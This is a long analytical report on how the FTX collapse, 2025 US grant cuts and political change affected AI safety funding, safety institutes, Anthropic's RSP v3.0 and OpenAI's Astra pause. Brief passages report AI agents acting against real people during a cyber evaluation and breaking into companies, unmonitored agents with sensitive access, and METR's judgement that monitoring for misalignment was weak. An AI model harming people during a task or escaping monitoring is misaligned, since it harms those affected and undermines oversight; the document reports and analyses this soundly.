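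The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, depended much more on FTX. FTX gave it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to an October 2023 court motion by the FTX estate, described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The center's total revenue that year was $6.66 million, according to tax filings collected by Cause IQ. If the two figures count the same payments, FTX supplied about 98% of its income.

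The estate sought a subpoena requiring the center to hand over information about the payments and any contracts. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that the estate told the court the center had rejected its earlier request. The payments ran from May to September 2022, so at least the last of them fell within the 90-day period.

The Center for AI Safety survived the loss of its FTX funding. In 2023 Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave it about $9.2 million, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. That was more than FTX had given, though it left the center reliant on another large donor. In May 2023, six months after the bankruptcy, the center published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and news outlets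 around the world covered it.

Researchers at universities had more varied experiences. At least 20 people at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, and Howcroft calculated that university projects had received over $13 million across all subjects. One student in the United States with a grant of more than $150,000 was trying to return it before the estate asked. A lawyer who had heard from about a dozen larger grantees expected many to wait and see. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford announced in September 2023 that it would return the roughly $5.5 million it had received from FTX and related companies, largely for pandemic research.

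The estate sometimes accepted less than full repayment. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had passed a $1.5 million grant on to charities before the collapse. GiveWell and the intermediary that had handled the grant each agreed to repay half, less costs, and in return the estate gave up any claim against the charities. GiveWell paid its share, $625,000, from unrestricted funds in May 2024. Effective Ventures, the owner of Wytham Abbey, repaid about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. Organisations with reserves could therefore protect the people they had funded, but a student who had already spent a grant on rent had much less to offer in a settlement.

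### Open Philanthropy's replacement grants

Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, pandemics or effective altruism community-building. They could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if they had the money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most applicants within six weeks, and sooner in urgent cases.

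Open Philanthropy judged each project by its usual standards, with some allowance for the value of continuity, whereas Soros's foundation had paid every eligible Soviet scientist who applied. Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject a sizeable share of the projects. It also declined to insure grantees against clawback, which one reader had suggested as a cheaper way to help. Another reader pointed out that insurance could make lawsuits more likely, because the estate would know that someone could pay.

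Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 helping individual grantees move to other work. That figure excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately. It did not publish a total for the programme, so nobody can say what share of the lost AI safety money it replaced. Berger writes only that it helped "some of those organizations".

According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022. Much of the loss came from a fall in the price of Meta shares. Two of the field's largest funders had relied on fortunes from technology and cryptocurrency, and both fortunes shrank in the same year, so having two such donors protected the field less than it might seem.

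From November 2022 until about the end of December, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in its longtermist programmes, which cover AI risk, pandemics and community building. To decide what it could still afford, staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own past spending in these areas would have met the new standard. The loss of FTX therefore also affected organisations that had never taken its money, because they now had to compete with its former grantees.

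Even so, Karnofsky expected total spending in these areas to stay level or rise. Berger later explained why a funder might give more after another funder collapses. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of total funding. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so it doubles if expected funding halves. Berger thought the collapse had cut expected future funding for global catastrophic risks by more than half, and Open Philanthropy decided to try to roughly double its spending on these risks over a few years.

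That took too long to help a student with a deadline in January. Between 2019 and 2022, its spending on these risks had grown more than sevenfold, while the number of staff who handled the grants had only doubled. In 2023 it mostly hired more grant staff, and its grants did not increase much.

### The shares in Anthropic

Some accounts of the collapse make the loss to AI safety look far larger than it was. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, which leaves about $30 million for the other organisations.

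Bankruptcy affects an investment differently from a grant. FTX had received Anthropic shares for its $500 million, so its estate owned something valuable. In 2024 the estate sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion in total, far more than FTX had paid. Anthropic did not have to return the money, and the buyers replaced FTX as shareholders.

The proceeds went towards FTX's debts, and the estate began repaying customers in February 2025. They will get back only a fraction of the cryptocurrency they had held, according to *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* (McGrath, 2025). The estate had calculated their claims from November 2022 prices, and cryptocurrencies had since become much more expensive.

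### Whether AI safety research shrank

AI safety as a whole seems to have kept growing after a short pause in new grants, and the best evidence comes from its funders. Open Philanthropy kept its spending on catastrophic risks roughly level in 2023, and the British and American governments created AI safety institutes. In June 2025 Good Ventures awarded $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety. That grant was nearly as large as everything the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety. But funding is only an indirect measure of research, and the field could have lost some of its people even as it received more money.

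It is very hard to estimate how much faster the field would have grown if FTX had survived. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI surged. Politicians began to discuss risks that few had taken seriously before. This new attention and money would hide any harm from the lost grants in figures for the field's total growth. Open Philanthropy's stock market losses would have the opposite effect, making the harm look larger, because they reduced funding for reasons unrelated to FTX.

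Comparing AI safety groups that FTX had funded with groups it had not would remove much of ChatGPT's effect, since both benefited from the interest in it. But it would also understate the damage, because the groups without FTX money suffered too when Open Philanthropy raised its standards. Comparing AI safety with pandemic research wouldn't help much either. FTX had funded both fields, but ChatGPT drew attention mainly to AI safety, so the difference between them would reflect the effect of ChatGPT more than the loss of FTX money.

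A better comparison might use the dates when the Future Fund paid its grants. A researcher who received a grant in October 2022 and one who expected the money in late November probably did work of similar quality. If the unpaid researchers were more likely to have left the field by 2024, the missing money would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still understate the harm, because the researchers who were paid in October worried for two years about having to return the money.

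## The 2025 change of US government, research grants and AI safety institutes

Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on 20 January 2025. Researchers could foresee a change of policy, but few seem to have prepared for the government to cancel grants it had already awarded. FTX's grantees lost their money because the donor was insolvent, whereas the US government could still pay and chose not to. Courts and Congress can overrule an administration, so American researchers had two possible remedies that FTX's grantees lacked.

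### How the government ended the grants

In his first two days in office, Trump signed executive orders telling agencies to stop funding "equity-related" grants and diversity programmes. According to Just Security, agencies then sent form letters cancelling grants that no longer served "agency priorities". The cancelled grants included research on health inequality, vaccine hesitancy, climate change and misinformation. The government also stopped grants to universities that it accused of tolerating antisemitism, whatever the research was about.

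The National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends roughly $47 billion a year on medical research. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,291 grants, worth $5.08 billion, that the NIH terminated between February and August 2025. Researchers had already spent a little over half of that money, and the NIH withdrew the remaining $2.45 billion. It froze another 1,534 grants.

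Harvard and the University of California, which were both in open conflict with the government, held almost half of the terminated grants. Multiplying their award totals by the shares cancelled gives a loss of about $1.8 billion, nearly three-quarters of all the money withdrawn.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research in most fields outside medicine. Physics Today reported that by 29 August 2025, volunteers tracking the cuts had listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million left to pay. The NSF's own later list has 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026). The larger sum probably includes money researchers had already spent. Nearly half of the grants on the NSF's list were for science education.

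A health department spokesperson defended ending "research that prioritized ideological agendas over scientific rigor", in a statement that the Association of American Universities (AAU) relayed. A White House spokesman told the news service Harvest Public Media that the administration was cutting "left-wing pet projects" and restoring public confidence in science, according to Texas Standard's *Scientists say Trump’s second term has been defined by slashed funding*. An elected government can reasonably change what it funds, and agencies have always set priorities. But this defence covers only grants that officials picked for their subject, and the NIH cancelled all its funding to Harvard, including funding for work that nobody had called ideological. Critics also objected that a government can change its priorities by declining to renew grants, without stopping projects halfway.

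### What the courts restored

In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ordered the NIH to restore nearly 900 grants. The same month a judge in California issued an injunction for University of California researchers who had lost grants from other agencies. In August she ruled that the injunction also covered the NSF's newer grant suspensions at the university's Los Angeles campus, and the NSF reinstated those grants immediately, according to Science (2025). She later also ordered the NIH to restore its grants to the university's researchers.

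Other researchers lost in court. The Guardian (2025) reported that a court in Washington refused to halt the NSF's terminations while a similar case continued. The court thought it probably lacked jurisdiction over cancellations that had already happened. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of the NIH grants in August, ruling five to four that such claims probably belonged in a court that handles contract disputes. Two scientists with identical termination letters could therefore get different outcomes, depending on where their universities or professional societies had sued.

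Some researchers found that the government had reinstated their grants but had no money left to pay out, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025). Others expected to lose their grants again. Harvard Chan School's *After some federal grants reinstated, researchers struggle to restart projects* describes confusion and delay even where the money was available. The NIH's director has also said that the agency will not renew diversity-related grants when they expire, so some restored projects may have gained only a year or two.

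The total amount of money restored is unclear. Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026), from the volunteers who track the cuts, puts the remaining loss at $518 million. An undated Grant Witness count lists 5,484 affected NIH grants, of which 3,372 (about 60%) were formally reinstated, and a current loss of $1.86 billion. The two loss figures may come from different dates or use different definitions.

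The recovery was weaker at the NSF. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) reports that grants still terminated in June 2026 had $762 million unspent, not much less than in August 2025, and that a new round of terminations had begun.

The change of government hurt individual research projects much more than it hurt the total budget. The administration proposed cutting NIH funding by 40% for 2026, but Congress passed a small increase instead in February 2026, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. Eos reports that the NSF also kept most of its money and distributed more than $8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

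### Interrupted trials, lost staff and fewer new grants

Medical trials are especially hard to restart, because a missed dose or follow-up visit leaves a permanent gap in the data. Patel, Liu and Jena examined all 11,008 NIH-funded trials active between late February and mid-August 2025. The 383 trials (3.5%) that lost funding had enrolled more than 74,000 people, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH Research Grant Terminations Disrupted Nearly 400 Active Clinical Trials* (2025).

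Not all of those people lost treatment. In 36% of the affected trials, researchers had finished collecting data, so the cuts threatened the analysis rather than the patients' care. More than a third of the trials were still recruiting. AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025) reports that the researchers who studied the terminations condemned them as wasteful and as an unethical risk to patients. But these researchers did not know why each grant had ended, and they relied on investigators' reports about their own trials, according to AJMC (2025). Some of the funding has since resumed.

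There is less evidence about staff. A researcher on childhood brain cancer told UMass Chan Medical School that she had about 25% of the previous year's funding and less than half of the staff. Hers is only one laboratory, but her account fits what Tham and colleagues found about late NIH renewals, where junior staff lost their jobs even when the gap lasted only a month or two. A court order that restores a grant after several months may come too late to keep the people the grant was paying.

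Oliveira and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the terminations disproportionately affected women and researchers early in their careers. Women led 46% of the terminated grants, but we can't tell whether that is high without knowing the share of all NIH grants that women lead. The paper also appears to misreport the share of money still unspent at cancellation. Its text gives 57.9% for women and 48.2% for men, but its tables show that the NIH withdrew 42.1% of women's award money and 51.8% of men's. The figures in the text seem to be the shares already spent.

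The paper's argument about early-career researchers is stronger if it concerns their vulnerability rather than the amount of money they lost. By the paper's figures, assistant professors, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students held over a quarter of the terminated grants but accounted for only about 4% of the money lost. A median loss of less than $20,000 is small relative to the national total, but it could end a doctoral student's project.

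New projects suffered as well. Unbreaking's *Medical Research Funding* reports that in February 2025 a ban on publishing official notices kept NIH review panels from meeting and stalled about 16,000 pending applications. By the spring of 2026, new NSF grants had "slowed to a trickle", according to a Grant Witness article summarised in Feedbagel's *NSF resumes grant terminations and suspends 18 UC Berkeley research grants* (2026). As in the pandemic, publication counts would take time to reflect these disruptions, so it is too early to say how much research the country lost.

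### The US AI Safety Institute under a new name

On his first day in office, Trump also revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about the models' training and the results of their safety tests. A new order the same week aimed to remove policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", as *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports.

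The US AI Safety Institute stayed open after the revocation. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Less than a week earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan that kept "safety" in the name and gave the body largely the same responsibilities.

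According to MeriTalk, Lutnick said earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He still wanted a place where companies could have a model checked. "We're not going to regulate it," he said at an awards ceremony in May 2025, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

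The centre's priorities changed more than its basic work. Its official remit now covers risks it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for hidden back doors and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. FedScoop judged its main role to be "more or less the same" as before. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, saw the survival of its core mission as a sign of bipartisan support.

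The centre's later work supports that judgement, at least until the summer of 2026. It published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's instructions. More leading companies had therefore agreed to government testing than under Biden, although the agreements remained voluntary.

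### Who tests models in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre then got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matters much less than what had already happened to the centre's leadership and publications.

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for its AI safety centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director, other staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's safety reports had stopped. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing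 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

The centre receives $10 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for it to get more money. The centre's support in both parties, the White House and industry may have made it safer than the research grants that were cancelled, but had not yet brought it a large budget.

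Control has moved towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the Commerce Department to work under Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal.

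Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics fear that political staff could weaken or withhold findings that embarrass an AI company. No one has shown that this has happened, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if it does.

Security agencies also do more of the testing now. A June 2026 executive order created a classified assessment of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the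 assessments, while the government keeps the final decision.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The White House then kept the framework from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a good case for some secrecy, because a detailed list of a model's hacking abilities would help attackers, but the case for keeping the test procedure secret is weaker.

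By late 2026, the government that had abolished the duty to report safety tests in 2025 was asking companies for more access. This was probably due in large part to the break-ins and the models' growing abilities, not just the institute's design. But because the institute had survived, the government had some experienced testers when it wanted them.

Congress may make the arrangement more durable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None is law, and most measures in the strongest bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

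### The UK institute kept its money

In February 2025 the UK government also renamed its AI Safety Institute, calling it the AI Security Institute, and directed it towards crime, weapons and national security. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a concession to the US government. The UK government presented it as a sharper focus, and the institute had studied cyberattacks and biological weapons from the beginning. Both accounts may therefore be partly right.

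The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK institute. The institute has also continued to publish, and in October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

In August that year, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during an evaluation. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause was due to an internal crisis and had nothing to do with a change of government.

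The UK also changed government, with Labour keeping the institute that the Conservatives had founded in 2023 after it won the July 2024 election. This makes the comparison with the United States more useful, though still loose. Unlike Trump, Labour had not campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy, and the new ministers had no reason to treat the institute as a Conservative project. Broad political agreement probably protected the British institute better than any feature of its legal status.

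### Paris, the network and the shared report

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, was the first test of cooperation between governments. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK did not. The US AI Safety Institute did not attend the summit.

The two governments gave different reasons for not signing the declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The UK government thought the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The refusals set back the series of summits that had produced the Seoul commitments, but the practical loss for AI safety was small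 because the declaration was not binding and barely covered dangerous abilities in advanced models.

The network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the Seoul statement of intent, has lasted longer than the summit might have suggested. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They have since run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The United States remained a member. As with the two national institutes, much of the technical work continued after "safety" was dropped from the name.

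Governments can agree on measurement more easily than on policy, since one that rejects regulation may still want reliable tests. It is harder to know how much the members share with each other. The American centre's remit includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, which is hard to reconcile with writing those standards jointly. If the centre also withholds its results from the public, its partners have to depend on private channels that the US government could close at any time.

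Countries cooperate in a different way on the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The UK government commissioned it after the first AI summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for the first full edition, which came out in January 2025.

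The second edition followed in February 2026 with more than 100 contributing experts, but this time the United States declined to back it. The work continued because the independent experts who wrote the report did not need US approval and the UK institute provided the staff who organised it. This protects the report from a change of US government, though it leaves the report more exposed to a change of government in the UK.

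## Company safety frameworks in 2026

The change of government in Washington also affected AI companies' own safety frameworks, though less directly than research grants. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, citing the political climate as one reason. In August OpenAI halted some of its training and held back a new model because of problems it had found in its own work. Keeping Anthropic's pledge would have been much harder than what OpenAI did, so the two decisions are less opposed than they look.

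### Anthropic's promise to pause

Like most later frameworks, the RSP of September 2023 tied safeguards to capability thresholds. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said it had hoped the original would lead staff to build safeguards sooner by making them a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Even then, Anthropic expected that it might be unable to meet the strictest levels alone, so its pledge depended partly on governments, which it hoped would be ready to help by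 the time it reached those levels.

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund take this to imply that Anthropic would stop if it thought the risks were too high.

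The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The clause was much easier to invoke in the second version. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

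Several companies are close together at the frontier, so it is fairly common for a company to have a rival with weaker safeguards. Well before 2026, the promise to pause had therefore become conditional on competitors' behaviour, although many people outside the company still thought it was firm.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who was at Open Philanthropy when FTX failed, led the rewrite. He has said that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause AI development.

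| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate | No such promise |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels beyond current abilities | Set for the next level only |
| Protection of model weights from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its Roadmap |
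| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards in place | At least ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For example, it recommends that developers whose models pass certain thresholds give a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

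Anthropic's safeguards depend on competitors under both versions of its framework, but the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If no company moves first, the strong safeguards stay in place only under the old version. The default in CERN's renewal clauses similarly determined what happened when governments failed to agree.

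Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop largely automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting them. Another is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic will grade its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.

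Anthropic's Risk Reports explain how a model's abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, and why the company decided to proceed. They also cover models used only inside the company if those models add significant risk. Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, so its own adds little. In that case, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

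Anthropic kept several internal checks. An officer oversees compliance, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, which earlier versions had mentioned only as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission of cyberattacks soon looked premature. By August, when OpenAI slowed down over a model's hacking abilities, Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

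### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

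It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", writing that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, it argued that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its own top security standard, which would stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, could not currently be met and would probably require help from national security agencies.

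Given these reasons, an outside shock explains only part of this case. A different government might have offered the security help or required every developer to adopt the same safeguards. But it would not have made biological tests less ambiguous, and competition had been growing for years. Anthropic also complained about slow progress over several years rather than a single event. The change of government probably made the old promise look less realistic, but Anthropic's explanation does not show that the company would have kept the promise without that change.

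The policy relies heavily on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If admitting this could force a pause lasting months, a company has a strong incentive to interpret an unclear test result as showing that the model is below the threshold.

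That incentive is real, though Anthropic's record is better than the argument implies. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were required. But it describes their cost as reasonable, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if the safeguards were impossible to build.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic changed its policy before it reached a point where the old version required a pause, and said that it wanted to do so before it reached the higher levels. The five countries that left the landmine treaty likewise left before they were at war. Unlike them, Anthropic had an escape clause it could have used in an emergency, but it chose to rewrite the policy openly.

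Critics think the early rewrite itself broke the promise, since the promise was part of why people had trusted Anthropic. Williams and Freund partly agree. They write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, despite the escape clause, and failed to correct that impression. People still disagree about how strong the original promise was.

The argument continued in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new RSP among Anthropic's failings, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's safety law, strictly filtering biological questions and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were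 sacrifices but thinks other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

Amodei's list is some evidence that the company will give up money for safety. It doesn't answer Calvin's point about the RSP, because a company chooses its own sacrifices, but a commitment is supposed to apply even when the company would rather do something else.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its decisions. They prefer the third option, partly because they had always doubted that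 Anthropic would pause.

Williams and Freund still have substantial worries. They think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they don't expect the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP and might now weaken them without publishing more in exchange. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could easily have made further promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases very capable models. They add that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

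### What outside reviewers made of the Risk Reports

The case for version 3.0 depends on whether the new reports disclose enough to make up for the lost promise. Anthropic must get outside review only if it has heavily redacted a report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. But it invited reviews before any model met that capability condition.

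METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's initial report from February 2026, on the risk that models could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

The next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses mistakes that include AI agents running without monitoring or restrictions while having access to sensitive resources. Companies rarely volunteer this kind of information, so these disclosures are good evidence that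 the reports are more than publicity.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes the company made to the RSP within six months of the February revision, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought its report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic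 had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A low rating based on models' limited abilities could become outdated within months as the models improve. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

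Anthropic has since given METR more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use company tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and used it heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR was able to list much of what was missing, but readers still have to take the most important evidence on trust.

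METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could now see the disagreement, but thresholds were evidently still hard to apply, as Anthropic had complained in February.

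### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development for models that reach its Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

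OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. The requirement applies when a model reaches Critical, so OpenAI acted a little earlier than it had to, while it was still unsure of Astra's level.

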